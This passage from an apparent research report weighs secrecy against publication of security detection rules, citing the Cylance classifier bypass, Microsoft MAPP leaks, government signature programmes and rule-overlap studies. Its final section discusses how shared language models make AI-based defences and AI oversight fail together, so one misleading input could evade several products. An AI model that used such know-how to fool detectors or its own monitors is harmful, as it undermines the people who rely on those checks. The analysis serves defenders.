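Skylight published without giving the vendor time to prepare a fix, although it withheld some details. BlackBerry Cylance (2019) denied that the bypass was universal and said it affected one of the product's anti-malware components "in certain circumstances". The company updated the product within days. According to the CERT Coordination Center, BlackBerry Cylance added checks for tampering, made the network less sensitive to features that appeared in unusual proportions, and removed the features that were easiest to manipulate. By September the company had asked SE Labs, an independent testing organisation, to examine the fix.

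The CERT Coordination Center expected the update to stop the published bypass and make similar ones harder to find. It doubted that the update had removed the underlying weakness, since the features that remained would "almost certainly" let attackers manipulate the result. It based this judgement on how easily researchers had deceived neural networks in other fields, such as face recognition, not on a test of the updated product. It also thought that Skylight's method of studying the product would probably work on other security products that rely on machine learning.

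Finding the weakness took skill, but the CERT Coordination Center warned that unsophisticated attackers could apply the bypass to any program they had. Until the update arrived, every customer relied on the same network, and its secrecy protected them only until someone who had found the weakness shared it.

### Leaks from trusted partners

A vendor may also have to share its secrets with other companies before they can help protect its customers. Microsoft gives security companies early details of flaws in its products through the Microsoft Active Protections Program (MAPP), so that they can prepare protections, including detection rules, for their own customers. The details typically arrive two weeks before Microsoft's monthly updates, according to Slashdot's *Microsoft Reportedly Cuts China's Early Access to Bug Disclosures, PoC Exploit Code*, which quotes The Register.

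These details describe flaws rather than detection rules, but an attacker who gets them early learns how to attack computers before the updates arrive, and can probably guess what the first rules will look for.

In July 2025 attackers exploited flaws in SharePoint, Microsoft's software for sharing documents within an organisation. Microsoft attributed the attacks to two groups linked to China. According to MSPoweruser's *Microsoft Probes MAPP Leak After Chinese Hackers Exploit SharePoint Flaws*, the attacks began on 7 July, hours after some MAPP members received details of the flaws, and Microsoft investigated whether a member had leaked them.

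The timing is suspicious, but it doesn't prove a leak. A researcher had demonstrated the main flaw at a hacking contest in Berlin in May, so people outside MAPP already knew it existed. Attackers may also have found it independently.

Microsoft restricted the programme the same month. Bloomberg Tax's *Microsoft Curbs Early Warnings to China Firms About Flaws* (2025) reports that the limits apply to members in countries that require companies to report flaws to the government, which would include China. About a dozen Chinese companies belonged to MAPP, according to Windows Central. They had been eligible for "proof of concept" code, which shows how to exploit a flaw. Microsoft will now send them only a general written description, and only when it releases the update.

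This wasn't the first suspected leak. FDD's *Microsoft Severs Chinese Access to Cybersecurity Vulnerability Information* (2025), a brief from an American think tank, describes the SharePoint case as part of a pattern. TecnetOne, a technology company, writes on its blog that Microsoft blamed a Chinese company for a leak in 2012 and suspected another during attacks on its Exchange email software in 2021. If so, the programme ran for at least 13 years with a risk of leaks that its contracts couldn't remove. Microsoft can expel a member who breaks the rules, but attackers will still have the leaked information.

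Swire foresaw this difficulty in 2001. He asked what would happen if Microsoft tried to tell only authorised technicians how to fix a flaw in its Outlook email program. Thousands of people, perhaps millions, would need the information, and he doubted it could reach all of them without also reaching hackers. Detection rules have the same problem, because a rule protects only the organisations that have it. The new limits on MAPP probably reduce the risk of a leak, but the Chinese members lose their head start, so their customers may wait longer for protection.

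### What secrecy buys

Keeping a defence secret mainly delays attackers. They have to find a copy of the product, study it or test against it, and repeat some of this work whenever the defence changes. A vendor that changes its rules faster than attackers can learn them may stay ahead, even if none of its secrets lasts long. If the product rarely changes, attackers eventually catch up.

Secrecy can also keep out attackers who lack skill. Security experts told Swire in interviews that knowledge of new attacks often spreads surprisingly slowly, and that many hackers follow step-by-step instructions and give up if one step fails. Swire accepts that secrecy has a "practical, albeit limited" benefit, but he was writing in 2001 and relied on interviews. AVCheck and the sites connected to it later sold attackers much of the skill they lacked, and the Cylance bypass took almost no skill to use once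 somebody had found it.

Secrecy helps a defender most when an attacker can't practise. Swire's example is an electricity grid with several control centres that an attacker would have to disable together. Outsiders can't buy a copy of the grid, and small probes won't reveal how the whole system responds, so an attacker can't test the full attack before launching it. A detection rule that one bank has written for its own payroll folder is similarly hard to practise against if it sends alerts without blocking anything. This may help explain why governments have built defence programmes on classified signatures.

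Secrecy gives very little protection against an attacker who has a copy of the defence, some skill and enough patience. It also does not prevent incidental evasion or add much to a rule that is already robust.

Many vendors keep their rules secret, but this isn't good evidence that secrecy protects customers. *A Theory of Disclosure for Security and Competitive Reasons*, which extends Swire's model, points out that a company may also hide information to gain an advantage over its competitors. Mutz and colleagues found that NIDS vendors refused to reveal their rules, even in return for feedback on how well they worked, because they feared that rivals would copy the rules. This can be a sensible business decision even if it doesn't stop an attacker who has downloaded the trial version.

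## Do defenders gain more from sharing rules than attackers do?

A company that keeps a good detection rule to itself stops attackers from reading it, but leaves other organisations exposed to an attack that the company knows how to detect. If it publishes the rule, more organisations can detect the attack, but attackers can also find out what to change to avoid detection. Whether defenders gain more than attackers depends mostly on what each side does in the weeks and months after publication, and there is much less evidence about that than about the rules themselves.

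### The case for publishing

Elastic sells security software and publishes its detection rules. Its *The secret is out* argues that keeping rules secret hides little, because criminals can already check whether a security product will detect them before they attack. AVCheck's customers paid for this kind of check.

Elastic also thinks that openness helps customers find gaps. It compares a security team to a guard who knows where each camera points and can give extra attention to the areas that none of them covers. Customers who can read the rules can see what the rules miss, and can cover those gaps by adding another tool or watching part of the network more closely. Outside experts can read the rules too, and may suggest improvements that the vendor's staff would have missed.

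Elastic is a vendor defending its own business practice, and it offers no measurements to support its case. It argues against secrecy by pointing out that data breaches keep increasing, but public rules have also become much more common, so one could just as easily blame those. The camera comparison also supports the opposite view, since a burglar who knows where the cameras point knows which areas they miss. Some people who work on open-source security tools acknowledge this problem. The abstract of the SoCal Linux Expo talk *Exposed Detection Rules* warns that open rules can give attackers "a roadmap to bypass defenses".

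A stronger argument is that there are more defenders than attackers. Lohn (2025) points out in *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* that nearly everyone has to defend a computer, or pay someone else to do it, while relatively few people attack them. When one defender discovers a new attack technique, the rest can soon detect it, often automatically, through updates to antivirus signatures or to YARA rules, which match patterns in files.

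Attackers risk more by sharing than defenders do. They exchange techniques on forums and in public toolkits such as Metasploit, but defenders can read the forums and download the toolkits. Lohn adds that attackers are often targets of sophisticated espionage. The security software on their computers is therefore more likely than most to be exposed to a new technique, and the software's maker can then protect all its other customers.

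Lohn expects these advantages to continue if both sides use AI agents, although he calls his assessments preliminary. He makes an exception for hardware flaws, which can be hard to fix, so attackers who share them lose less when defenders find out.

The argument from numbers is also incomplete, because most organisations that run the same rule only receive what a few have found. One evasion may work against all of them, so an attacker can benefit from it without sharing it.

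Defenders can also pool their knowledge without publishing it. *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Brundage, Avin and colleagues, 2018) gives spam filtering as an example of a defence that improves with centralisation. A large email provider can learn from spam sent to any of its users and improve the filter for all of them. The provider doesn't have to reveal how the filter works, so the example supports sharing knowledge more than making it public.

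### What classified signatures added

The US government has tried sharing signatures widely while keeping them secret. In May 2011 it began the Defense Industrial Base pilot, which used classified signatures from the National Security Agency to protect companies that supply the American military. Internet providers checked the companies' incoming email against the signatures and quarantined malicious messages.

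The Pentagon was enthusiastic at first. About halfway through the pilot's planned 90 days, Deputy Defense Secretary William Lynn said it had revealed "hundreds of signatures we wouldn't previously have seen" and stopped hundreds of attempted intrusions (Miles, *Sharing intelligence helps contractors strengthen cyber defenses*).

A study that the Pentagon commissioned from Carnegie Mellon University was less positive. The Pentagon gave it to Congress but did not publish it. The Washington Post reported its findings in *Cyber defense effort is mixed, study finds* (2012). According to the Benton Institute's summary of that article, the signatures were "stale when deployed" early on, and in many cases they stopped nothing that the companies couldn't have blocked themselves.

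According to the Post's figures, repeated by the news site ExecutiveGov, the pilot covered 17 companies and detected 52 cases of malicious activity. Only two of those detections, under 4 per cent, depended on NSA data that the companies didn't already have. This is hard to reconcile with Lynn's figure of hundreds of intrusions, though he may have counted individual blocked messages while the study counted cases.

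The study found that internet providers could be trusted with NSA data, and that the signatures could particularly help companies with less mature defences. Large contractors such as Lockheed Martin and Raytheon, which both took part, can afford their own security teams and probably already knew much of what the NSA offered. By October 2012, five of the 17 initial members had left the programme that followed the pilot, according to *Pentagon cyber-threat sharing program lost participants* (Lim, 2012).

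The Department of Homeland Security (DHS) ran a larger system, EINSTEIN, to check traffic between civilian government agencies and the internet. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, reviewed it in *DHS Needs to Enhance Capabilities, Improve Planning, and Support Greater Adoption* (2016). By then EINSTEIN had more than 9,000 detection signatures, with about 2,300 switched on at any time. Most of these signatures were available in commercial products, so only some of what EINSTEIN looked for was secret.

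DHS originally planned to use classified indicators, such as malicious addresses and files, to block attacks in all types of traffic. This proved too expensive, and in May 2012 the department decided to have internet providers do the blocking, with the classified indicators held in suitable facilities. At the time of GAO's review, the blocking covered only email and internet address lookups, and only five of the 23 agencies required to use EINSTEIN were receiving it.

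GAO concluded that EINSTEIN "may do little" for agencies that already had a signature-based system. DHS officials acknowledged that many agencies' own systems probably ran more signatures than EINSTEIN did. Agencies without strong systems relied on EINSTEIN more, much as the less mature companies had the most to gain from the pilot.

GAO also found that the signatures gave some coverage for 29 of 489 known vulnerabilities, or 6 per cent, in five common programs, including Flash and Microsoft Office. Officials replied that they had designed EINSTEIN mainly to stop foreign states, not to cover every vulnerability. It did better against advanced threats, with reasonable coverage of eight of the 12 that GAO checked and partial coverage of the other four.

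Five agencies confirmed receiving 56 notifications from DHS. They described 31 as timely and useful, and seven were false alarms.

The Washington Times (2018) reported White House budget office data showing that EINSTEIN had detected 379 of 39,171 incidents since April 2017, or about 1 per cent, down from 3.6 per cent in the previous 15 months. These percentages may understate EINSTEIN's performance if the totals include incidents that its sensors could not have seen, such as a lost laptop. In a later review, GAO found that DHS had improved the system but still had more to do.

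These reviews can't show whether secrecy was worthwhile, because nobody tested the same signatures in both secret and public form. DHS also had no measure of how accurate or effective EINSTEIN's detection was. But the reviews suggest secret signatures are expensive to distribute and often duplicate what well-equipped defenders already have.

### How Russia's SVR responded to exposure

Publication can also prompt attackers to change their methods. In July 2020 (The Washington Times, 2021), British, American and Canadian agencies published a report on how the SVR, Russia's civilian foreign intelligence service, had used malware called WellMess and WellMail against organisations developing COVID-19 vaccines. Security researchers know the SVR's hackers as APT 29, the group that the lolcads bloggers imitated.

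Ten months later, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) said the SVR appeared to have reacted to the earlier report by changing its methods to avoid detection. It issued this advisory, *Further TTPs associated with SVR cyber actors* (NCSC, 2021; CISA, 2021), jointly with the American cyber security agency CISA, the FBI and the NSA. The SVR's hackers had begun using Sliver, a free tool that security testers use to imitate attackers. The NCSC thought this was probably an attempt to keep access to some of the organisations where the hackers had already installed WellMess or WellMail.

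Critics of publication would predict this, but the new tool had a disadvantage for the SVR. Sliver's source code is public, so defenders could study it. The NCSC learned from the code how Sliver constructs its web requests. It then published 11 Snort rules that match those requests and three YARA rules for the program itself, all of which the SVR could also read.

Sliver also made the SVR harder to identify, because security testers use it legitimately. The NCSC warned that detecting it doesn't necessarily mean that APT 29 has broken in. The SVR often used separate servers to control Sliver at each victim, which makes sharing lists of those servers less useful to defenders. A list from one victim won't help another where the SVR used different servers.

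The NCSC's account is a judgement about the SVR's motives, and the SVR may have had other reasons to change tools. The July report exposed the malware as a whole, so any reaction may have had little to do with particular detection rules. The NCSC also didn't say how many organisations used the report to find and remove the old malware before the SVR switched, so we can't tell whether publishing it did more good than harm.

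### How maintainers revise public rules

Defenders also change their rules after publication. *Evolution of Log-Based Detection Rules in Public Repositories* (Long and Evans, 2026) traced the histories of 6,859 rules up to April 2026. The rules came from Sigma and Splunk Security Content, a public rule set from the SIEM vendor Splunk.

Most edits in these repositories change only descriptions or formatting. Long and Evans therefore converted each version of a rule into a diagram of its logical conditions and compared the diagrams. They counted a revision only if the conditions for matching a record had changed.

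| Measure | Sigma | Splunk |
|---|---|---|
| Rules studied | 4,204 | 2,655 |
| Rules with revised logic | 56.0% | 56.2% |
| Median time to first revision, among revised rules | 61 days | 147 days |
| Revised rules first changed after more than two years | 8.1% | 14.2% |
| Median gap between revisions that widen a rule | 125 days | 187 days |
| Median gap between revisions that reduce false alarms | 32 days | 110 days |

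The 61-day figure covers only rules whose logic has been changed, and some of those changes may have had nothing to do with attackers. It therefore doesn't measure how long Sigma's maintainers take to respond to an evasion. Of the 44 per cent of rules whose logic nobody has changed, some may be sound and others may have gaps that no one has noticed.

Long and Evans used the language model GPT-5 to infer the purpose of each revision from the text of the rule. In Sigma, 41 per cent of revisions widened a rule to detect more, and 30 per cent reduced false alarms. The rest did both or had no clear purpose. Even a revision that widens a rule may only add a newly discovered tool to a list, without closing any gap that attackers were using.

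The time between revisions suggests that maintainers fix false alarms faster than missed attacks. Long and Evans think this is because false alarms appear soon after organisations start using a rule, while maintainers widen rules gradually, as people discover new threats. This favours attackers, because a successful evasion raises no alert for anyone to complain about. Dhananjeyan and U suggested a similar reason why exclusions last so long.

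Some rules never reach a stable form. About 30 per cent of Sigma's rules and 26 per cent of Splunk's have alternated between widening and narrowing. For example, one Splunk rule detects new administrator accounts by looking for the creation of an account and its addition to the administrators' group. Its maintainers have repeatedly switched between requiring both events and allowing an alert after only one.

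Long and Evans attribute this switching between broad and narrow versions of a rule to an unresolved choice between detecting more and raising fewer false alarms. The switching may inconvenience an attacker, since an evasion that works on the narrow version may fail on the broad one, but the attacker may also benefit when the maintainers switch back. Among rules that had changed direction at least twice, 58 per cent of Sigma's and 74 per cent of Splunk's were still switching at the end of the study.

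### When publication pays off

Whether publishing a rule helps defenders overall depends on how many install it before attackers adapt, and on how much effort adapting takes. A simplified example with invented numbers shows how these two factors interact.

Suppose attackers use one tool against ten randomly chosen organisations a day for 100 days. A tenth of all organisations already have a private rule that detects the tool. If they keep it secret and the attackers never learn of it, the rule will detect 100 of the 1,000 attacks. If they publish it on the first day and the attackers change tools after day 45, the outcome might be:

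| Days | What happens | Organisations with the rule | Attacks | Detected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–7 | Defenders publish the rule, but few others have installed it | 10% | 70 | 7 |
| 8–30 | Some organisations install it | 30% | 230 | 69 |
| 31–45 | Most organisations now have it | 70% | 150 | 105 |
| 46–100 | Attackers use a new tool that the rule doesn't detect | 70% | 550 | 0 |

Publication leads to 181 detections, compared with 100 under secrecy, even though the rule is useless for more than half of the period. The result depends heavily on when the attackers change tools. If they switch after day 10, the public rule detects only 16 attacks, fewer than it would have if kept secret. With these numbers, publication detects more attacks than secrecy only if the attackers are still using the old tool on day 34.

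This can reverse if attackers find it hard to adapt. Suppose they abandon the old tool after day 10 but need two weeks to prepare a new one, and can't attack in the meantime. They then launch 140 fewer attacks. Publication has therefore prevented or detected 156 attacks, including the 16 detections, which is again better than secrecy. If the attackers can switch to a free tool the same afternoon, the defenders gain almost nothing from forcing them to change.

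The comparison also changes if defenders can share the rule widely without publishing it. A vendor that secretly installed it at 40 per cent of organisations would detect 400 of the 1,000 attacks, as long as the rule didn't leak and the attackers couldn't learn it by testing. Antivirus companies can distribute signatures on this scale through automatic updates, while the government's classified programmes struggled to reach that scale.

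Nobody appears to have measured the quantities that decide the outcome in practice:

- how quickly organisations install a new public rule
- how long attackers take to adapt to it, and how many never do
- how much time and money adapting costs them
- how many attacks the same rule would have detected if it had stayed secret

Long and Evans measured how often maintainers revise rules, not how soon anyone installs the revisions. They call for research that links rules' histories to false alarms and analysts' decisions in real security operations centres, but such research would still leave out the attackers' side. The SVR case shows only that one very capable group changed tools at some point within ten months.

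Publishing detection rules is probably worthwhile against attackers who reuse other people's tools and don't follow what defenders publish, because they may never adapt. It is much less clearly worthwhile against a group like the SVR, which could respond to a new rule before many organisations have installed it. Even then, a public rule may help organisations find intrusions that have already happened, because attackers can't always erase the records they left behind.

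## How alike are the defences that organisations run?

The third condition is that the same evasion works at many organisations, which depends on how alike their defences are. Defences can be alike in the products organisations buy, the rules they load, how they adjust those rules and, if the defences use AI, the underlying models. Counting each product's customers is therefore not enough to show how alike the defences are.

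### Market shares

*Parsing the Modern Endpoint Protection Market* (2025), by the research company IDC, describes the market for endpoint security, which includes EDR, as fragmented, with no dominant vendor. Microsoft (2025) announced that IDC had ranked it first by market share for the third year in a row, and that its share had grown from 25.8 per cent in 2023 to 28.6 per cent. Microsoft has an interest in publicising this figure, but the estimate comes from IDC, which doesn't sell endpoint security.

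The market has become more concentrated. IDC put CrowdStrike's share at 17.7 per cent and Microsoft's at 16.4 per cent in the year to June 2022. In IDC's broader category of corporate endpoint security, the six largest vendors took 55.2 per cent of revenue in 2022, up from 48.7 per cent in 2021 (IDC, 2023).

If we assume, as a rough approximation, that each vendor's share of revenue equals its share of organisations and that each organisation runs only one product, Microsoft's leading share of 28.6 per cent means that two organisations picked at random would both run its product about 8 per cent of the time. Matches among other vendors' customers would raise the total to at most about 27 per cent, because none of those vendors is larger than Microsoft. At least about 73 per cent of pairs would therefore run different products.

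But an attacker doesn't need two particular organisations to run the same defences. An evasion that worked on all of Microsoft's customers would cover more than a quarter of the market, which is enough for a criminal willing to rob any organisation. A spy who wants one company's secrets benefits only if that company is a Microsoft customer.

The market may also be more concentrated within some groups of customers than it is overall. IDC reports that vendors' shares vary with customer size, so a gang that attacks only small firms may find their defences more or less alike than those across the whole market.

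### Snort's rules and Suricata's

Market shares don't show which rules the software runs. Asad and Gashi compared the rules for the two main open-source network intrusion detection systems, Snort and Suricata. Between May and October 2017, they checked for updates every 15 minutes and saved each new version of Snort's three rule sets and of ET Open, the free set for Suricata. They also saved both systems' blacklists of internet addresses that had sent malicious traffic.

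| Comparison | Total found in either | Found in both |
|---|---|---|
| Snort's subscriber and registered rules, counting each version | 12,257 | 12,161 (99%) |
| Snort's and Suricata's blacklisted addresses | 177,504 | 3,991 (2%) |
| Snort's and Suricata's rules, by content | 23,014 | About 100 at any one time (under 1%) |

Snort's non-paying users ended up with almost the same rules as its paying users once their 30-day delay had passed, but Snort's and Suricata's rules had very little in common.

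The figure for rules by content probably exaggerates the difference. The suppliers number their rules separately, so Asad and Gashi matched rules by their content field, which holds the text or pattern that a rule searches for in traffic. About a quarter of the rules have no such field and were left out. More importantly, two people who write rules for the same attack may well pick different parts of it to search for. Their rules would then count as unrelated, even if both detect the attack.

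Blacklists don't have this problem, because an internet address is the same whoever lists it, but the two lists still hardly overlapped. Of the 3,991 addresses that appeared on both, 79 were never on both at the same time. An attacker whose server was on one supplier's list could therefore often use that server against the other supplier's customers.

Asad and Gashi note that Snort and Suricata can use each other's rules and blacklists, and they recommend that organisations able to run only one of the systems combine both sets. A Snort user who follows this advice may have more in common with some Suricata users than with other Snort users. For these systems, the source of an organisation's rules therefore defines a variety better than the program it installs.

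### Do Snort and Suricata detect the same attacks?

Asad and Gashi tested whether differently written rules raise alerts on the same attacks, using 14 days of traffic recorded at City, University of London. Snort and Suricata rarely raised alerts on the same connections. On 1 August 2017, Snort alone raised alerts on 1,012,895 connections, Suricata alone on 777,204, and both on 53. On the other days, both raised alerts on between 8 and 248 connections.

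The researchers later wrote that the tiny overlap in these numbers was "not a true depiction" of how the two systems differ (Asad, Adhikari and Gashi, 2023, *A perspective–retrospective analysis of diversity…*). If the numbers were right, the systems would have almost no alerts in common, and an attacker who had evaded one would know nothing about their chances against the other.

The earlier test counted an alert as shared only if both systems gave the same time and the same source port, a number the sender's computer picks more or less at random for each new connection. If an attacker guesses passwords over 200 connections, Snort might raise an alert on the first and Suricata on the third. Both have detected the attack, but the test would record two unrelated alerts. Snort also tends to group malicious connections that occur close together and raise a single alert for them all, which makes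 exact matches even rarer.

In the new study, Asad and colleagues matched alerts only by the two computers' addresses and the port the attacker contacted. They also used recordings whose creators had labelled each connection as malicious or harmless. The university's traffic had no such labels. One recording, from July 2017, contained password guessing, attacks on websites and infiltration of a network of 25 machines. The other, from February 2018, contained attacks on web applications in a network of about 450 machines. The researchers ran both recordings through about 70 sets of rules from 2017 to 2020.

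They then compared two ways of combining the systems:

| When the pair raises an alert | Malicious traffic detected | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Either system raises one | More than Snort or Suricata alone | More than either alone |
| Both systems raise one | Less than either alone | Fewer than either alone |

Some of this result is guaranteed. A pair can't detect less than its better system when one alert is enough, or more than its worse system when both must alert. The size of the gap is more informative, because identical systems would produce no gap. In both recordings, Asad and colleagues found that when one alert was enough, the pair detected much more malicious traffic on average than Snort or Suricata did alone, so each system must have caught a good deal that the other missed.

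The overlap was also unstable. On the 2017 recording, the share of malicious traffic that both systems detected rose by up to 36 per cent between the 2019 and 2020 rules. On the 2018 recording, it fell by about 5 per cent between the 2018 and 2020 rules. When one alert was enough, the detection rate rose by more than 12 per cent from 2019 to 2020 on the 2017 recording and never changed by more than 1 per cent a year on the 2018 recording.

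The jump in 2020 could have happened even if the two suppliers had not begun to write similar rules. A new Snort rule that year raised an alert whenever the system had not seen the normal opening exchange of a connection. It went off thousands of times and, according to Asad and colleagues, contributed to large rises in both Snort's detections and its false alarms. Such a broad rule can make two systems agree more often without describing any particular attack.

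Asad and colleagues advise caution because they used only two recordings of modest size and left both systems on default settings. Whether some alerts count as false alarms also depends on who is judging. Several rules raise alerts on remote desktop connections, which let someone control a computer from elsewhere. The creators of the recordings counted all such connections as harmless, but many organisations are wary of them.

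Both studies measured how often the two systems miss the same ordinary attacks. Neither tested evasions, so they don't show how often an evasion of one system also works against the other. Still, the result fits with that of Mutz and colleagues, whose evasion of Snort failed against RealSecure because the two products checked different things.

### Shared blind spots in endpoint products

Commercial endpoint products seem more alike than Snort and Suricata, at least in the attacks their makers choose to cover. In *How does Endpoint Detection use the MITRE ATT&CK Framework?*, Virkud, Inam and colleagues (2024) compared the rules of three commercial products with Sigma's. ATT&CK is MITRE's catalogue of attackers' techniques, and the version in the study listed 191. Vendors label each rule with the techniques it is meant to detect.

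| Rule set, October 2022 | Labelled rules | Techniques covered | Share of 191 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carbon Black | 867 | 105 | 55% |
| Splunk | 911 | 100 | 52% |
| Elastic | 473 | 92 | 48% |
| Sigma | 2,195 | 151 | 79% |

The three vendors also gave similar priority to the same techniques. For each product, Virkud and colleagues ranked the techniques by the share of rules devoted to them, then compared the rankings. On a scale where 1 means an identical order and 0 means no relation, each pair of products scored between 0.63 and 0.74. Sigma's ranking was moderately similar to all three.

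None of the commercial products had a rule for 53 of the techniques, or 28 per cent. Sharing is probably not the main cause of these gaps, although they look like the correlated failure that worries critics of shared defences. Three of the researchers studied the descriptions of these techniques and found that 21 had no effective method of detection. Another 13 targeted systems that endpoint software doesn't run on, and eight took place on other companies' platforms, as when an attacker reads the staff's social media pages.

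Buying a second endpoint product won't close those gaps. Sigma must cover at least 13 of the 53, since it covers 151 techniques and the commercial products together cover only 138. But some of Sigma's coverage, like that of the commercial products, comes from rules of low importance. When Virkud and colleagues counted only the rules that Splunk and Elastic rated as high risk, each product's coverage fell to about a quarter of the catalogue.

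The catalogue is also too coarse to show whether one evasion would work on two products, because products that cover the same technique may detect different ways of carrying it out. Virkud and colleagues therefore also searched the rules for the names of particular threats, such as malware, hacking groups and known software flaws. They found 191 named threats, which is coincidentally the same as the number of techniques. Only nine appeared in all three commercial products, and 153 appeared in just one.

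This time the products look very different, but the researchers strongly warn against concluding that a product misses a threat its rules don't name. The vendor may already detect it with a general rule, or may have left the threat's name out of the description.

Products sometimes give similar rules different labels. Elastic and Splunk both have a rule for suspicious use of nslookup, a standard Windows tool for looking up internet addresses. The only difference Virkud and colleagues found in what the rules check for was one extra command option in Splunk's. But Elastic labels its rule as detecting remote control of a computer, while Splunk labels its rule as detecting data theft. In another case, one sample command would have triggered rules in all three products, but Splunk labelled its rule differently from the other two.

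Rules this similar could share the weakness that Uetz and colleagues found in Sigma rules, because they also depend on how the attacker words a command. An attacker who reworded a command to avoid Elastic's nslookup rule would have a good chance of avoiding Splunk's too. This is an inference from the text of the rules, as the study included no evasion tests.

### How copied rules drift apart

Some of the resemblance between products comes from copying. *Credible Threat Detection?* (Virkud, Wang and Bates, 2026) reports that commercial vendors often draw on crowdsourced rules, as do companies that run security for customers without their own security staff. A customer may therefore depend on Sigma's rules without having heard of Sigma.

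Virkud and colleagues compared rules that had been copied from Sigma to SIEM vendors, or from vendors to Sigma, and found that the versions had diverged. For example, Stellar Cyber's copy of the root rule is narrower than the original.

Differences between a vendor's copy of a public rule and the current public version can help either attackers or defenders. A vendor that copied a Sigma rule two years ago may not have adopted the maintainers' later changes. Its customers are better protected than Sigma's users if one of those changes added a careless exclusion, and worse protected if it closed a gap. An attacker who has read only the public version can't tell which has happened, but will probably be right about most of what a recent copy contains.

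Virkud and colleagues also noticed cases in which the community's changes to commercial rules could make them easier to evade. They describe this as an anecdotal observation, so it doesn't show how common the problem is. Still, a local variation isn't automatically an improvement, because it can make an organisation's defences different by adding a weakness that other organisations don't have.

### What one operations centre does with its rules

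Even organisations that install the same rules may not detect the same things. *Ruling the Unruly* (Teuwen, Mulders and colleagues, 2025) studied a commercial security operations centre that monitors other organisations' networks with Suricata. The centre combines public rules, including ET Open, with commercial rules and rules it writes itself. Over time it used about 290,000 rules, counting each revision separately.

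The centre treats about 9,000 of its rules as background information that doesn't need investigating. Of the rest, only 791, or fewer than three in a thousand, raised an alert during 390 days at the two customers in the study. Comparing installed rules therefore mostly means comparing rules that raise no alerts.

A rule that has raised no alerts may still be useful, since the attack it describes may not have happened yet. The centre reported 42 security incidents in this period. In ten of them, the only rules that helped were ones nobody had updated for more than two years. In another four, the only rules that helped were at most a week old.

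Operations centres with the same suppliers can still detect different attacks, because each centre decides which rules to disable and how often to update them. Teuwen and colleagues note that centres often disable old rules. A centre that had disabled all of these would have had no rule to detect ten of the 42 incidents, and one that updated its rules once a month would probably have missed most of the other four.

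What a customer detects also depends on what it chooses to monitor. The larger customer, an educational institution with more than 50,000 internal addresses, mainly monitored important machines such as its DNS servers, which translate website names into numerical addresses. More than 90 per cent of the inspected traffic was DNS traffic, so rules that search web pages or downloads for malicious content had little to search. Rules that match the names of malicious websites helped detect 32 of the 42 incidents. A company that used the same rules but monitored its employees' laptops could have detected quite different incidents.

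Staff at the centre also tune the rules, mostly by suppressing those that raise too many false alarms. Teuwen and colleagues give two examples of noisy rules. One raises an alert when someone outside the network scans it with OpenVAS, a free tool for finding vulnerable computers. Almost any organisation connected to the internet can expect such scans, so the rule is noisy nearly everywhere. The other matches a label that programs written in the Go language send by default, so it is noisy only where harmless Go programs are running.

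Tuning can therefore make organisations more or less alike. An attacker could guess that many centres have suppressed the OpenVAS rule, because they all have the same reason to. The attacker would need to know what software a target uses before guessing whether it has suppressed the Go rule.

Exclusions also differ between organisations, perhaps more for network rules than for Sigma rules. Teuwen and colleagues trained software on rules they had labelled by hand, and used it to estimate that about 85 per cent of the rules in the free and paid Emerging Threats sets have no exclusions. If one of these rules causes too many false alarms, an organisation has to write its own exclusions or switch the rule off, and an attacker who downloads the public set will not see either change.

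An experienced analyst can rewrite a noisy rule instead of suppressing it. At the researchers' request, one of the centre's analysts rewrote some of its noisiest rules, for instance so that they raised an alert only when an attack had succeeded. Over 27 days on the centre's customers' networks, the new versions raised 167,245 fewer alerts than the originals, a 98 per cent reduction. When tested on a set of recorded attacks, they still detected all the successful ones but did not flag a failed attempt at password guessing.

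Perhaps few organisations have an analyst with time to tune the rules. Many smaller ones buy the service from a centre like this one, whose customers share the analyst's changes as well as the original rules. Tuning makes these customers' rules different from those of other Suricata users, but not necessarily from one another's.

### Defences built on the same AI models

Defences that use AI may be harder for each organisation to vary. A security company can train its own model, as Cylance did, or adapt a general language model from one of a few large developers. If several companies adapt the same base model, an input that misleads it could mislead all their products, even if the products have different names and instructions. Customers can add instructions or examples, but unlike users of a Sigma rule, they usually can't find the faulty part and rewrite it.

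Different base models could also fail together, because their developers train them on much of the same public text. Suppose two AI systems each miss ten of every 100 attacks. About one attack in 100 will get past both if their mistakes are independent, but ten will if they miss exactly the same attacks, in which case adding the second system doesn't stop any more attacks.

In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared the mistakes of more than 350 language models, using questions from two public leaderboards and a task in which models screened job applicants' CVs. On one leaderboard, when two models both answered a question wrongly, they gave the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time. If two models picked wrong answers at random on a question with four options, they would match a third of the time.

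Kim and colleagues found that models from the same developer or with the same architecture tended to make similar errors. The larger and more accurate models also had highly correlated errors, even when their developers and architectures differed. A customer who buys the best model from each of two rival developers may therefore get less variety than they expect.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) reached a similar conclusion in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*. Two accurate models agree on most questions because both are usually right, so the researchers developed a measure of similarity that corrects for this and focuses on mistakes. They found that models' mistakes became more similar as the models became more capable. Models that graded other models' answers also favoured models whose mistakes resembled their own.

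Neither study tested models on detecting attacks, and the 60 per cent figure doesn't carry over to that task. A detector usually has only two possible answers, malicious or harmless, so two detectors that both miss an attack have given the same wrong answer. The important measure is how often detectors miss the same attacks, and a leaderboard of general questions doesn't provide it. An attacker would also search for inputs that mislead one model, and these could mislead another more or less often than the overlap in ordinary mistakes suggests.

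### Where the monoculture is real

The evidence for a monoculture is strongest among organisations that get their rules from the same supplier and don't change them. In 2017, Snort's non-paying users received new rules after a delay, but then had almost the same rules as paying users. An evasion of one of those rules would probably have worked on anyone who had that rule switched on. ET Open users had a different set of rules, so an attacker had to do most of the work twice to evade both sets.

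The vendor of an endpoint product usually supplies its detections, so the product's market share is a better guide to how many organisations have the same ones. Even the largest group of organisations sharing the same detections is therefore probably no bigger than Microsoft's share of the market, unless rival vendors have copied the same rules. None of these studies measured how much Microsoft's customers differ in their settings.

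The industry isn't a monoculture in this sense. All three commercial products failed to cover the same 53 techniques, which leaves many organisations with the same gaps, but most of those gaps would remain even if every vendor wrote its rules independently. AI could make defences more alike across vendors, because products that look unrelated may depend on the same base model. Customers may have no way of finding this out, but an attacker could discover it quite quickly by testing the same input on several products.

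## What does a shared weakness cost?

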